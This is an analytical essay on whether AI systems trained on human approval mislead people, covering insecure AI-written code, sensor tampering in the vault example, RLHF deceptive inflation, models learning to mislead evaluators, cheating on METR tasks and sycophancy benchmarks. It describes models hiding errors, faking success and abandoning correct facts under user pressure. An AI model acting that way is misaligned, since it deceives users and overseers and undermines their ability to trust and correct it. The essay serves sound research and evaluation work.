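These are hazards, but the models may not have noticed them, so it is less clear that they are concealing them. *DualGauge* (2025) found that even models that clearly know the relevant defences don't reliably write secure code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, mentions an earlier study in which ChatGPT was aware of potential vulnerabilities but still often wrote code that couldn't withstand an attack. But a model that knows about a type of flaw may not recognise it in the program it is writing. A better test would be to ask the same model to attack the code it had just written. If it broke in immediately, that would show it had at least been able to see the flaw.

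*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) describes behaviour closer to that of a human simulator. The researchers gave coding agents identical tasks alongside existing code that was either secure or insecure. In real C and C++ projects, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4% lower when similar code nearby was insecure. Agents copied more of the flaws when told to follow the existing style, and warnings about the existing code reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Insecure code had little effect when its type of flaw couldn't apply to the new task, which suggests that the agents were copying particular mistakes rather than becoming generally careless. Even agents with strong security skills copied flaws, writing roughly what a programmer on that project might have written.

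That comparison with human programmers also complicates the claim of added harm, because people write insecure code too. The 150 vulnerabilities behind the *Last Secure Code Benchmark* tasks are real, so a low score doesn't show whether ordinary programmers would have done better. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes an experiment that put GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, in situations where human developers had introduced flaws. Copilot reproduced the flaw more often than the fix, though less consistently than a human developer would.

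An example with invented numbers illustrates when the model's work makes things worse. Suppose a company's programmers write 100 features a year, 10 of them with a serious flaw, and human reviewers catch 6 of those. The company then lets an AI write the code and has a human simulator review it. The simulator is exactly as good at spotting each type of flaw as the reviewers were.

| Who writes the code | Serious flaws | Flaws caught | Flaws that get through | Change from the human baseline |
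|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write 100 features | 10 | 6 | 4 | None |
| AI writes 100 features with familiar flaws | 10 | 6 | 4 | None |
| AI writes 300 features with familiar flaws | 30 | 18 | 12 | 8 more |
| AI writes 100 features, and people can't recognise half the flaws | 10 | 3 | 7 | 3 more |

If the AI writes the same amount of code with the same kinds of flaw, the mild view holds, even though the code is insecure. If it writes three times as much, more flaws get through simply because there is more software. The company might reasonably decide that 200 extra features are worth the additional flaws.

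The bottom row is more troubling because the company takes on extra danger without getting extra features. If the AI also recognises the five flaws that people can't, those flaws are concealed hazards. A direct translator would warn about them, but the human simulator approves the code.

So the model's own work can cause added harm if relying on people would have kept the dangerous code out of use, perhaps because human programmers would have written something simpler or human reviewers would have refused to approve code they couldn't follow. The amount of harm also depends on how much code the AI writes and how strange its flaws are. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* describes AI agents as writing much of the code that now ships, so a larger volume is plausible. There is less evidence that the flaws are strange. The benchmark's tests cover 24 recognised types of weakness, including 21 of the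 25 on a standard list of the most dangerous, so they measure how often agents make familiar mistakes. A system that chose designs by how good they looked to people could make strange flaws more common, because a flaw that nobody sees doesn't lower a design's score.

### Attackers with better-informed tools

An old flaw does little damage while nobody knows about it. If attackers have models that report flaws and defenders have a model that only repeats human opinion, the attackers may find the flaw first.

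HotHardware's *Google Detects First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Used by Threat Actors* describes a criminal group that has already used AI to find an unknown flaw in a popular system administration tool and write an attack that got around its two-factor authentication. Google says its discovery of the flaw may have prevented a mass attack. The cost can also be low. Forescout spent an estimated $1,200 to $2,300 running generally available models, although its researchers also needed about 80 hours to validate the results and had put considerable work into building the system. Anthropic expects that many companies will soon develop models as capable as Mythos Preview.

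Attackers can also get around a human simulator by having it propose attacks and seeing which ones work, rather than asking it whether a program is secure. Whether a break-in succeeds doesn't depend on what any human reviewer believes. Defenders can test their own software in the same way. Carlini and colleagues had an automatic tool that could confirm memory errors almost perfectly, but they had no equally reliable check for logic errors, where the software does something it shouldn't without any obvious sign.

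Evidence from actual attacks gives this reply some support, but less than one might expect. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google counted 141 exploited vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attacks on previously unknown flaws rose from an average of 8 a month to 11. But Google's researchers think most of the growth came from flaws that had already been disclosed. In one case, a defensive AI agent found a flaw and attackers were using it within four days of its publication, so they were exploiting a published warning rather than a concealed hazard.

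Suppose that attackers do get much better at finding undisclosed flaws. A company has 20 of them, and the chance that attackers find and use any particular one in a year rises from 1% to 10%. The company should now expect two break-ins a year instead of 0.2. It would also expect two if it had relied on human advisers, because it would have the same flaws and face the same attackers. A direct translator that revealed the flaws in time to fix them would benefit the company about ten times as much as before. The better attackers therefore greatly increase the loss from not knowing about the flaws, but they don't add any harm beyond what the company would face with human advisers.

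The model's answer adds danger only if it leads a company to do something it wouldn't have done on a person's advice. Some of the software that Forescout studied runs in medical and industrial equipment, and some of the affected products no longer have a vendor to fix them. If a hospital asked an engineer whether to connect an old device like this to its network, she might well say that nobody had checked it for years and that it would be safer to keep it isolated. A human simulator that repeats her caution leaves the hospital no worse off. If it says only that there are no known flaws, the hospital may connect the device and expose a flaw that the engineer's advice would have kept out of attackers' reach.

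## What happens when plans are chosen by simulated approval

An AI that chooses plans by simulated approval, like the one in the vault, generates a large number of plans and carries out the one with the highest score. The score is the model's estimate of how good the plan would look to a person. By contrast, a hospital that asks about an old device has its own reasons for asking, and nobody picked the device from thousands because an engineer would approve it most readily.

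This breaks the mild view's second condition, and a judge who is exactly as perceptive as before can then approve far worse plans.

### One bad plan in a hundred

Suppose one in a hundred plans that the vault's AI generates tampers with the camera, and the footage from those plans looks better than any honest plan's. Suppose also that people judge honest plans correctly. If the owner sees plans picked at random, she will misjudge about 1% of them, which is a good record.

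Now the AI generates *n* plans and carries out the one with the highest score. An honest plan wins only if all *n* plans are honest, so the chance that a tampering plan wins is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The chance is 1% for one plan, 9.6% for 10 plans and 63% for 100. A longer search is more likely to find a plan that fools the owner, even though she is no easier to fool. If tampering is much rarer, an even longer search gives the same chance. With one tampering plan in a million, it reaches 63% after a million plans.

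This result depends heavily on the assumption that the tampered footage looks better than all honest footage. Suppose instead that nine honest plans in every hundred produce footage that looks just as good, and the AI picks at random among the plans with the best-looking footage.

| Plans considered | Chance of tampering if it looks better than any honest plan | Chance of tampering if nine honest plans in 100 look just as good |
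|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 6.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 10% |

In the right-hand column, the risk stops growing at one in ten however long the search goes on. The danger therefore depends on how hard the job is to do properly. Tampering has no advantage when many honest plans also produce a perfect-looking result. But if hardly any plan can stop a very skilled robber, putting a photograph over the lens may be the only way to get perfect footage. People are most likely to want a superhuman AI's help with jobs that are this hard.

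A search also favours plans that people overrate by honest mistake, but this does less damage. Suppose each plan's score is its true worth plus a random error, and both follow bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winner's lead over a typical plan will be real and half will be error. The owner gets a plan that is worse than its score but still better than average. Tampering can leave her with nothing, because the score no longer depends on what happens to the diamond.

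Human advisers also select for approval, as when an architect shows clients the designs they are likely to love. If human advisers drew up ten plans for the vault and picked the one that looked best, they would run the same 9.6% risk, so the human adviser baseline already includes some of this harm. The AI adds to the harm by searching far more plans than people could.

### A check that removes only the obvious tampering

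The reporter was supposed to solve this problem. For each predicted outcome, the owner asks it whether the diamond is still on its pedestal, and she rejects the plan if the answer is no. Christiano and colleagues point out that she doesn't need to understand how the tampering works to reject the plan. With a direct translator, even an arbitrarily powerful search would not reward plans that fool the camera.

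A human simulator brings back the incentive for sensor tampering, which means changing what cameras, logs or tests show without producing the result they are meant to measure. It filters out clumsy attempts, leaving only tampering that people can't detect. Suppose one plan in 100 tampers and the simulator catches nine out of ten of these, so that one plan in 1,000 tampers and gets past it. For a plan picked at random, this cuts the risk by 90%. But after a search through 1,000 plans, the chance that a tampering plan wins is 63%, and after 10,000 it is above 99.99%. The check only means that the search has to cover ten times as many plans to reach the same risk.

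Christiano and colleagues treat a person who visits the vault and writes a report as one more sensor. In the worst case they imagine, the vault's AI, probably together with other AI systems, incapacitates the visitor and writes the report itself. The principle also applies to less extreme cases, because a plan can score well by changing any evidence the simulated person relies on, including written evidence from other people.

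### The return people believe they got

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyze this mathematically for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models. People compare pairs of outputs and say which is better, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the developers train the AI to earn high predicted reward. RLHF therefore selects by simulated approval, although it adjusts the AI gradually instead of picking from a list of plans.

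Earlier theory assumed that the people giving feedback could see everything the AI did. In practice, somebody might rate a chatbot's answer without seeing the web pages it used. Let *s* stand for everything that happens during one attempt at a task. Its true return, *G*(*s*), is the total reward the attempt deserves. A person sees only part of it, such as a log, and forms beliefs about what might have happened. The return she believes she got is:

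*G*obs(*s*) = Σ (the probability she gives to *s*′ after seeing the log) × *G*(*s*′)

The sum covers every course of events *s*′ that she thinks might have happened. The formula resembles the one for the human simulator, since the real events affect the result only through how they look to a person.

When the human evaluator compares two attempts, she is more likely to prefer the one with the higher believed return, and more reliably so as the difference grows. With enough comparisons, RLHF can infer the believed return of every attempt, up to a constant that makes no difference. It then favours the behaviour with the highest average believed return, because nothing in the data distinguishes believed return from true return.

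The overestimation error is the amount by which people judge an outcome to be better than it is, or zero if they don't overrate it. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways in which training can go wrong, both in comparison with the behaviour that has the highest true return:

- Deceptive inflation means that the AI has a higher average overestimation error and a higher believed return.
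- Overjustification means that the AI has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return.

Deceptive inflation doesn't require the AI to intend anything. Overjustification is less intuitive, because keeping people informed usually seems good. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets with an adviser for an hour a week. The student could describe last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the time to discuss what to do next, but instead spends the whole hour describing the work in great detail. The adviser ends up better informed about the work, but most of the meeting has been wasted.

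Their Theorem 4.5 concerns cases where RLHF favours a behaviour that isn't truly optimal over one that is. It proves that the favoured behaviour must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is fairly simple. On average:

Believed return = true return + overestimation error − underestimation error

The behaviour RLHF favours has a lower true return than the truly optimal behaviour, but people believe its return is higher. This is possible only if people overestimate the favoured behaviour more than the optimal one or underestimate it less, which are the two failures.

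The theorem assumes unlimited comparison data from one evaluator with fixed preferences, to whom the same events always look the same. It also assumes that she forms beliefs about everything that might have happened and averages over them, which Lang and colleagues admit is unrealistic. They regard this assumption as generous to RLHF, since real people's mistakes could make things worse. They also leave out one obvious way for the AI to mislead people, which is to tell them the task went well.

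This result shows the direction in which training pushes the AI, but not how far. It also doesn't establish added harm, because it compares the AI with the best possible behaviour instead of with human advisers. An AI could inflate its results and still do better than any person.

Lang and colleagues also consider an evaluator who knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Her beliefs are right on average, so there is no false impression for RLHF to exploit. In the vault example, an owner who knew that the AI picks the best-looking of 100 plans would put the chance of tampering at 63% before watching any footage.

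They call this case unrealistic, but a human simulator's answers depend on which person it simulates. Someone who knows that a search chose the plan because it looks good will be much more suspicious than someone who thinks the plan is ordinary. A reporter that learned from people watching ordinary plans will probably simulate the less suspicious person.

### An installation that fails silently

Lang and colleagues illustrate the theory with an AI assistant that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log. Installing the driver earns 1 point and installing CUDA earns another 10, while a failed attempt to install CUDA loses 5. The assistant can also tell the computer to discard error messages. A failure hidden this way loses 6 points, because the evaluator would rather know about it.

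Suppose the CUDA installation works half the time. If it fails and the assistant hides the error, the log shows only the driver. The log would look the same if the assistant had installed only the driver. The evaluator thinks these two explanations are equally likely. The first is worth −5 points and the second is worth 1, so she values the log at −2. She values a log with an error message at −4, so she prefers the log that hides the failure to one that reports it honestly.

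| After installing the driver, the assistant | True return | Believed return | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

RLHF teaches the assistant to hide errors because this maximizes the return the evaluator believes she is getting. She thinks the results have improved from 3.5 to 4.5, when they have fallen to 3. The loss is only half a point, but she has no reason to look for it because everything she can see is getting better.

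Whether this counts as added harm depends on what a human technician would have done. A technician who tried CUDA and left the errors visible would have earned 3.5 points, half a point more than the assistant. One who stopped after the driver would have earned 2 points fewer than the assistant, even though the assistant hides its failures.

The evaluator could protect herself by being more suspicious. If *h* is the probability she assigns to a hidden failure when the log is silent, she values a silent log at 1 − 6*h*. This is worse than a visible failure only when *h* is more than 5/6, or about 83%. Lang and colleagues trained assistants with different levels of suspicion and different penalties for hiding errors, and the assistants switched between hiding errors and showing them at the levels predicted by the theory.

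A suspicious evaluator can also make the assistant perform worse. Suppose CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, so the assistant should install the driver and stop, for 1 point. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure values this at −4.4. She correctly values an open attempt to install CUDA at −2.5. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. This overjustification loses 3.5 points, far more than the hidden errors did.

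In a second example, the assistant installs Python, a programming language, and then NumPy, a package for it. A successful NumPy installation leaves nothing in the log unless the assistant asks for a long report, which the evaluator dislikes. Again the installation works half the time. If she is 90% confident that silence means success, RLHF teaches the assistant to skip installing NumPy. She then believes she is getting 4.5 points beyond those for Python, but she is getting none, and trying to install NumPy without the long report would have earned 2. The assistant doesn't even need to hide an error, because she already assumes that silence probably means success. If her confidence is only 10%, the assistant installs NumPy but produces the long report.

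### When it helps to account for what people can't see

Ordinary RLHF causes part of the trouble by treating people's choices as if they had seen everything. Lang and colleagues tried giving the learning system information about what the evaluator could see and what she believed, so that it could search for true returns that would lead a person with those beliefs to make those choices.

In tests with a simulated evaluator on four cases, two from each installation example, ordinary RLHF failed every time. The corrected version found the truly best behaviour in three.

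It still failed when CUDA had an even chance of installing and the evaluator thought a quiet log was equally likely to mean a hidden failure or no attempt. This happened because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant told the computer to discard errors. The evaluator's choices therefore reveal only the average value of these two kinds of success, weighted by how likely she thinks each is.

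Suppose she thinks errors are equally likely to be switched on or off. Adding 100 points to the value of success with errors off and subtracting 100 points from the value of success with errors on wouldn't change any of her choices. But an assistant that learned these altered values would always switch the errors off, and more comparisons of the same kind would never correct it.

Lang and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. Suppose some set of rewards could produce a certain change to the returns, and the change averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every log she might see. Her feedback then can't rule out that change, even if we have a perfect model of her. Lang and colleagues call such changes the ambiguity. The NumPy example has none, so the correction worked in both of its cases. Both CUDA cases have the same ambiguity. The correction failed in one, and they attribute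 its success in the other to luck.

The correction is also hard to use outside these tiny examples, because someone has to specify the evaluator's beliefs. Small enough errors in those beliefs cause only small errors in what the system learns, as long as the feedback leaves no ambiguity about the returns. If ambiguity remains, a set of returns that fits all the feedback can lead to even worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF.

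Another of their suggestions is to let people ask the AI about the parts they can't see, but this wouldn't help if the AI answered as a human simulator.

### Training a model to convince its judges

The installation examples use invented rewards and a simulated evaluator. In a blog post also called *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang and colleagues say the work closest to theirs is an experiment with real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe that experiment in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They tested whether RLHF made small language models better at their tasks or only better at convincing people.

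In one task, the model answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and writing an argument for its choice. Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of such arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots.

The other task was programming. Wen and colleagues first observed that people checking programs mostly wrote two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests in the official set. This crude rule was a surprisingly good human simulator. Its verdicts correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person and another. Actual correctness correlated with people's verdicts at only 0.49.

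They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python, and paid them more for correct judgments. The readers had three minutes for each answer and could see the passage. The students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. Nobody knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Judgments that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after RLHF |
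|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3%, then 45.7% | 29.6%, then 47.9% |

The right-hand column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. In all three cases, the share of answers people approved rose by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points after RLHF, though the answers were hardly more accurate. With the reward model made for the reading task, people were wrong more than half the time.

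The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests for them. But these programs were harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the programmers relied more heavily on testing. Wen and colleagues describe faulty programs that passed every test their evaluator wrote. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the model's earlier attempt at the same problem had passed 58.3% and was easier to recognize as faulty.

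Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the approval signal caused the problem.

This evidence that selection by simulated approval makes people worse judges is weaker than it looks. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only two kinds of task, gave people little time, asked only whether an answer was correct, and didn't compare more and less capable judges. The study also turned out to have more serious problems.

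### What the reading models could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code. In the reading task, the reward models saw the question, the two answers and the model's argument, but never the passage. They could therefore judge whether the argument sounded good, but not whether it was right. The model that wrote the arguments saw only the beginning of each passage during training, which Chandna and colleagues estimate was too little to determine the answer in 86% to 88% of cases.

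They then reran the version with the general reward model and gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer language model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. The model no longer earned more reward at the expense of accuracy.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the longer passages. When they shortened the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the model still didn't trade accuracy for reward. They didn't repeat the tests on people, so nobody knows whether people would have found the improved model's remaining errors easier or harder to spot.

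Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply included in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They say they withheld the passage from the reward model because real people don't have time to check a long article for every answer, and that cutting inputs short is common outside the richest AI companies. They still maintain that the models learned to mislead people without anyone intending it.

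This defence is only partly convincing. Busy people do approve things they haven't checked, but they can usually catch a few false claims, whereas a reward model without the passage can't detect any. The model that wrote the arguments also had little chance of being right, so it could learn little except how to sound right. Wen and colleagues tested something close to the left-hand column of the earlier table, where faking success beats any honest attempt. Chandna and colleagues moved the experiment towards the right-hand column by making honest success possible.

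The programming result holds up better, though Chandna and colleagues did not rerun that part. The experiment's code also cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the model's programs, which could have encouraged dense code. They say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows much about how strong the incentive is in ordinary training.

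### Telling shoppers what they want to hear

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, avoid the problem of missing information by controlling what the AI knows. "Bullshit" is the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that shows no concern for whether it is true. In their experiment, an AI shopping assistant has a table of product features, while the customer can see only the prices. The customer wants a particular feature, and the table entry for the cheapest product shows that it has the feature, shows that it lacks it, or is blank.

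They compared a small model, Llama-3-8b, before and after RLHF that aimed to satisfy customers immediately. Another language model classified its claims.

| What the assistant's table says | Assistant says the product has the feature, before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| It has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| It lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each situation was equally common in the experiment, so when the assistant said that a product had the feature, its table supported the claim about 73% of the time before RLHF and 39% afterwards. An assistant that always said yes would have scored 33%, so after RLHF a customer could learn almost nothing from a "yes".

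The training doesn't seem to have confused the model about the products. Liang and colleagues estimated its beliefs separately, from the probabilities it gave to answers on multiple-choice questions, and concluded that it had mostly stopped reporting what it believed. Those probabilities are a fairly loose measure of belief, but the model had access to the correct information when it said a product had a feature it lacked.

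Added harm is easier to see here than in the reading experiment. A competent shop worker with the same table would have told most customers that the feature was missing. The model's answers included this fact in 61.9% of cases before RLHF but only 25.8% after. People who bought the product on the model's advice would have been worse off than if they had asked the worker.

But the assistant wasn't behaving as a human simulator. A customer who sees only the price doesn't know whether a television has the feature she wants, so a model that reported what she would believe on that evidence would say that it couldn't tell. Training for approval instead pushed the assistant towards the answer she would most like to hear. So this kind of training can produce something worse than a model that faithfully reports human opinion.

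The experiment has limits. Llama-3-8b is an old, small model, and Liang and colleagues deliberately used the cheapest product, which made honest answers more likely to disappoint customers. The result shows how badly training can go when its only target is a customer's immediate satisfaction, but developers who also penalise false claims would be training on a different signal.

### Eleven hours or 270

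Much more capable models can also appear to succeed far more often than they really do. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In a June 2026 post about OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours if it counted cheating as failure and over 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR didn't regard these figures as robust.

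A company that scored the model only by whether it appeared to finish its tasks would get something like the larger number. If the company then used that score to choose between models or plans, it would favour successful cheating along with real ability.

A model can cheat on a task without representing what any person would believe about the result, so this cheating isn't by itself evidence of human simulation. METR recognised enough of it to calculate both figures, and a human simulator with METR's knowledge would have reported that cheating too. Any judge, real or simulated, would have more trouble with cheating that METR would have counted as honest work.

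## Confident answers where people are confidently wrong

A judge who mistakes cheating for honest work does less damage if she admits she isn't sure. The mild view's third condition is that people are less sure where they are more often wrong, and that a human simulator reports their doubt.

A blind spot is a class of questions on which people are systematically wrong and do not suspect it. Plain ignorance is much less dangerous, because people know about it. Few people could say how many beetle species live in Peru, but they know they couldn't, so they would look it up or ask a biologist. In a blind spot, people see no reason to check. A doctor's mistake reflects a blind spot if a second doctor would make it just as confidently, but not if the second doctor would probably catch it.

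### One patient, two questions

The best objection to the idea that human simulators are dangerous is probably that a faithful one would copy people's doubt along with their opinions. Human advisers usually say when a question is too hard for them, and the model would reproduce that doubt, so people would be warned whenever a question was too hard for them to judge.

Having an AI report what people would believe works when people recognise that a question is hard. Suppose a doctor in 1980 examines a patient's stomach ulcer through an endoscope. She knows she often can't tell by eye whether such an ulcer is cancerous, so she says it is probably harmless and takes a tissue sample to make sure. A model that simulated her would give the same uncertain answer, and the patient would get the same test.

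The patient then asks what caused the ulcer. The doctor says it was too much stomach acid, perhaps made worse by stress. She has no particular doubt about this. She learned it in medical school, and drugs that reduce acid do heal ulcers, although the ulcers tend to return when patients stop taking them. She doesn't think of an infection because she believes that bacteria can't survive in stomach acid. But a bacterium now known as *Helicobacter pylori* caused most ulcers, as the Australian doctors Robin Warren and Barry Marshall began to show a few years later, in work that won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. A model that perfectly copied this doctor's level of doubt would have expressed none about her explanation.

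The patient is still no worse off than if she had asked the doctor, so the mild view holds in this example. It is harder to defend when an AI's work is unfamiliar to people. Suppose a company's advisers are normally 95% sure and right 95% of the time, and the company investigates any answer with less than 80% confidence. It then considers 100 AI-generated plans of an unfamiliar kind, on which the advisers are right only 60% of the time. If the advisers recognise the difficulty, they report 60% confidence and the company investigates every plan. If they don't, they still report 95%, so the company investigates none of the plans and makes 40 mistakes when it expected 5.

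### What "95% sure" measures

A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 95% of the days for which she gave a 95% chance of rain. A human simulator can be similarly well calibrated, but it forecasts whether a person would agree with a claim, not whether the claim is true.

Suppose 95% of experts would accept a false claim, and the model reports that it is 95% sure the claim is true. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecast accuracy, squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

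Score for predicting whether a randomly chosen expert accepts the claim = 0.95 × (1 − 0.95)² + 0.05 × (0 − 0.95)² = 0.0475

Score for predicting whether the claim is true = (0 − 0.95)² = 0.9025

This number predicts the experts' answers as well as anyone could without knowing which expert will answer, but as a guide to the facts it is far worse than saying "I don't know."

Comparing the model's confidence with the truth might not expose the problem. Suppose 95% of experts accept each of 1,000 claims, and 950 of the claims are true. A model that gives each claim 95% confidence is then perfectly calibrated to both the experts and the facts. But the 50 false claims might all be about the causes of ulcers, and the model would be wrong every time on that subject.

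It also matters whether "95%" is the share of experts who would say yes or how sure a typical expert would be. If 100 experts are each 60% sure of a claim, all 100 will say yes when they have to choose. A model that reports the share will give 100% for a claim that no expert is sure of. The formula for the human simulator uses the person's own probability, so it would preserve the 60%. A model trained on yes-or-no labels may not, because the labels record only the choices.

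### Four people a model might simulate

The size of the blind spots depends on whom the model simulates. It could simulate the user asking the question, an average rater whose judgments went into its training, the consensus of experts, or an expert who has all the evidence the model has.

Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model trained on a wide range of right and wrong answers might learn to give the top-voted answer on Quora, a question-and-answer website. In the essay's joke about simulating a Quora user, somebody asks for a superintelligent insight and the model replies that his outgroup causes all problems. The answer a model aims for may even depend on how the question is worded. A model that says a broken mirror brings bad luck might call this a superstition when asked whether it is true.

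Suppose an AI in 1980 has worked out what causes ulcers by analysing a large number of tissue samples and medical records. A man who blames his ulcer on his boss asks the AI what caused it.

| Whom the model simulates | Its answer | Doubt in the answer | What the man probably does |
|---|---|---|---|
| This user | "Your job is too stressful" | As little as he has | Takes a holiday |
| An average rater | "Stress and spicy food" | Some about which matters more | Takes a holiday and eats blander food |
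| Expert consensus | "Too much stomach acid" | Some about what causes the acid, almost none about infection | Takes a drug that heals the ulcer until he stops |
| An expert with all the model's evidence | "Probably a bacterial infection" | Depends on how far the evidence persuades her | Takes antibiotics and is probably cured |

The AI has the right answer in every row. Simulating a better-informed person helps, but only the last simulation avoids the blind spot people had in 1980.

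Even that row is optimistic. When Warren and Marshall presented their evidence, many specialists were unconvinced, and some suspected that the bacteria had contaminated the samples or arrived after the ulcers formed. Marshall drank a culture of the bacteria in 1984 and became ill, but a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health did not recommend antibiotics for infected ulcer patients until 1994. A simulated expert given ten minutes with the evidence might well have repeated the consensus, though ten years of thought would probably have led to the right answer. A superhuman model might also have some evidence that no expert could follow.

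Such an expert isn't quite a direct translator, because she draws her own conclusion. But the more evidence and time she has, the closer her answer should be to the model's.

### Misconceptions from the web

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests whether language models repeat common misconceptions. It contains 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on subjects such as health and law. GPT-3 claimed that coughing can help stop a heart attack and that cracking your knuckles a lot may lead to arthritis. Of the four targets, the average rater is the closest match for these answers, although GPT-3 was imitating people who write on the web rather than people who grade answers.

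The best model avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. The 58% overstates how often the model gave a correct answer, because "no comment" counted as truthful. Its answers were both true and informative only 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person. Larger models generally did worse, although they did better on similarly worded questions that didn't involve misconceptions. We would expect this if larger models were better at imitating what people write, including people's mistakes.

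The human result came from one participant, who could search the internet and had about two minutes per question. A company that replaced such a person with a model that imitated the web would therefore have got worse answers, which is added harm. But Lin and colleagues had dropped questions that GPT-3 consistently answered correctly, so the results don't show how often GPT-3 would have misled people on ordinary questions.

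These results are now out of date. In 2025, Lin and colleagues released a version of TruthfulQA with one true and one false answer to each question. *new improved multiple choice truthfulqa* reports that the most capable models now often score highest, and that the strongest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was probably close to human performance. It partly attributes these scores to the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

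High scores on TruthfulQA have also become harder to interpret. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% on the older multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. The new version has a milder form of the same flaw. In *Judging by the Cover* (2026), Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues used six features of the answers' wording, mainly the number of negative words, to tell true answers from false ones with 69% accuracy. The difference in negative words is partly to be expected, because the right reply to a misconception is often "no". Namjoo and colleagues have also published a reduced set of 476 questions on which the same features do little better than chance.

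Even a perfect TruthfulQA would cover only misconceptions that somebody has already corrected. A model could avoid these by simulating experts instead of the general public, but it would then repeat the experts' errors. Testing for those errors is difficult because the examiners would need answers that experts don't have. One possible test is to train a model only on texts written before 1980 and ask it what causes stomach ulcers, since experts learned only later that bacteria cause most of them.

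### Giving in to the person who asks

Researchers have collected much more evidence about models that agree with the mistakes of the user they are talking to, which they call sycophancy. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one language model play a stubborn user who believed something false and argued with another model for up to 25 turns. The user might insist that traffic lights detect cars by weight, when they use electromagnetic sensors that detect metal. Tang and colleagues tested each model on 100 such claims, and counted it as giving in only if it asserted the false claim in its own voice and without conditions.

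| Model | First reply lacked the correct fact | Failed within 5 turns | Failed within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6% | 51% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3% | 42% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2% | 25% | 65% |

The last two columns include the questions that a model got wrong at the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged the replies, which may have affected its own score, but its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's on 88 of 100 sampled turns.

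A perfect simulation of this user would have agreed with him immediately, but these models nearly always began with the correct fact and gave it up later. Three of them also wrote out reasoning before they replied. When they gave in, that reasoning often still contained the correct fact, in 83% of cases for Gemini and DeepSeek and half for Claude. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek's reasoning described agreement as a lie and planned a corrective note, but the reply left the note out, which is almost exactly what a human simulator would do.

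The user's arguments don't seem to be the main reason the models gave in. Emotional appeals came just before the model weakened its position 44.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for appeals to logic, which were mostly fallacies.

Few real users would argue about traffic lights for 25 turns. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested models in shorter, more natural conversations, in which a simulated user sent five messages. Eight recent models failed in 26% to 64% of 390 conversations, and GPT-6 Astra, one of the most capable, failed in 27%. The failures included unearned praise and one-sided advice, but the most common was abandoning a sound position under pressure, which happened in 33% of conversations on average. These rates are probably higher than most users would see, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario and kept one that one of the eight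 models had failed, if there was one.

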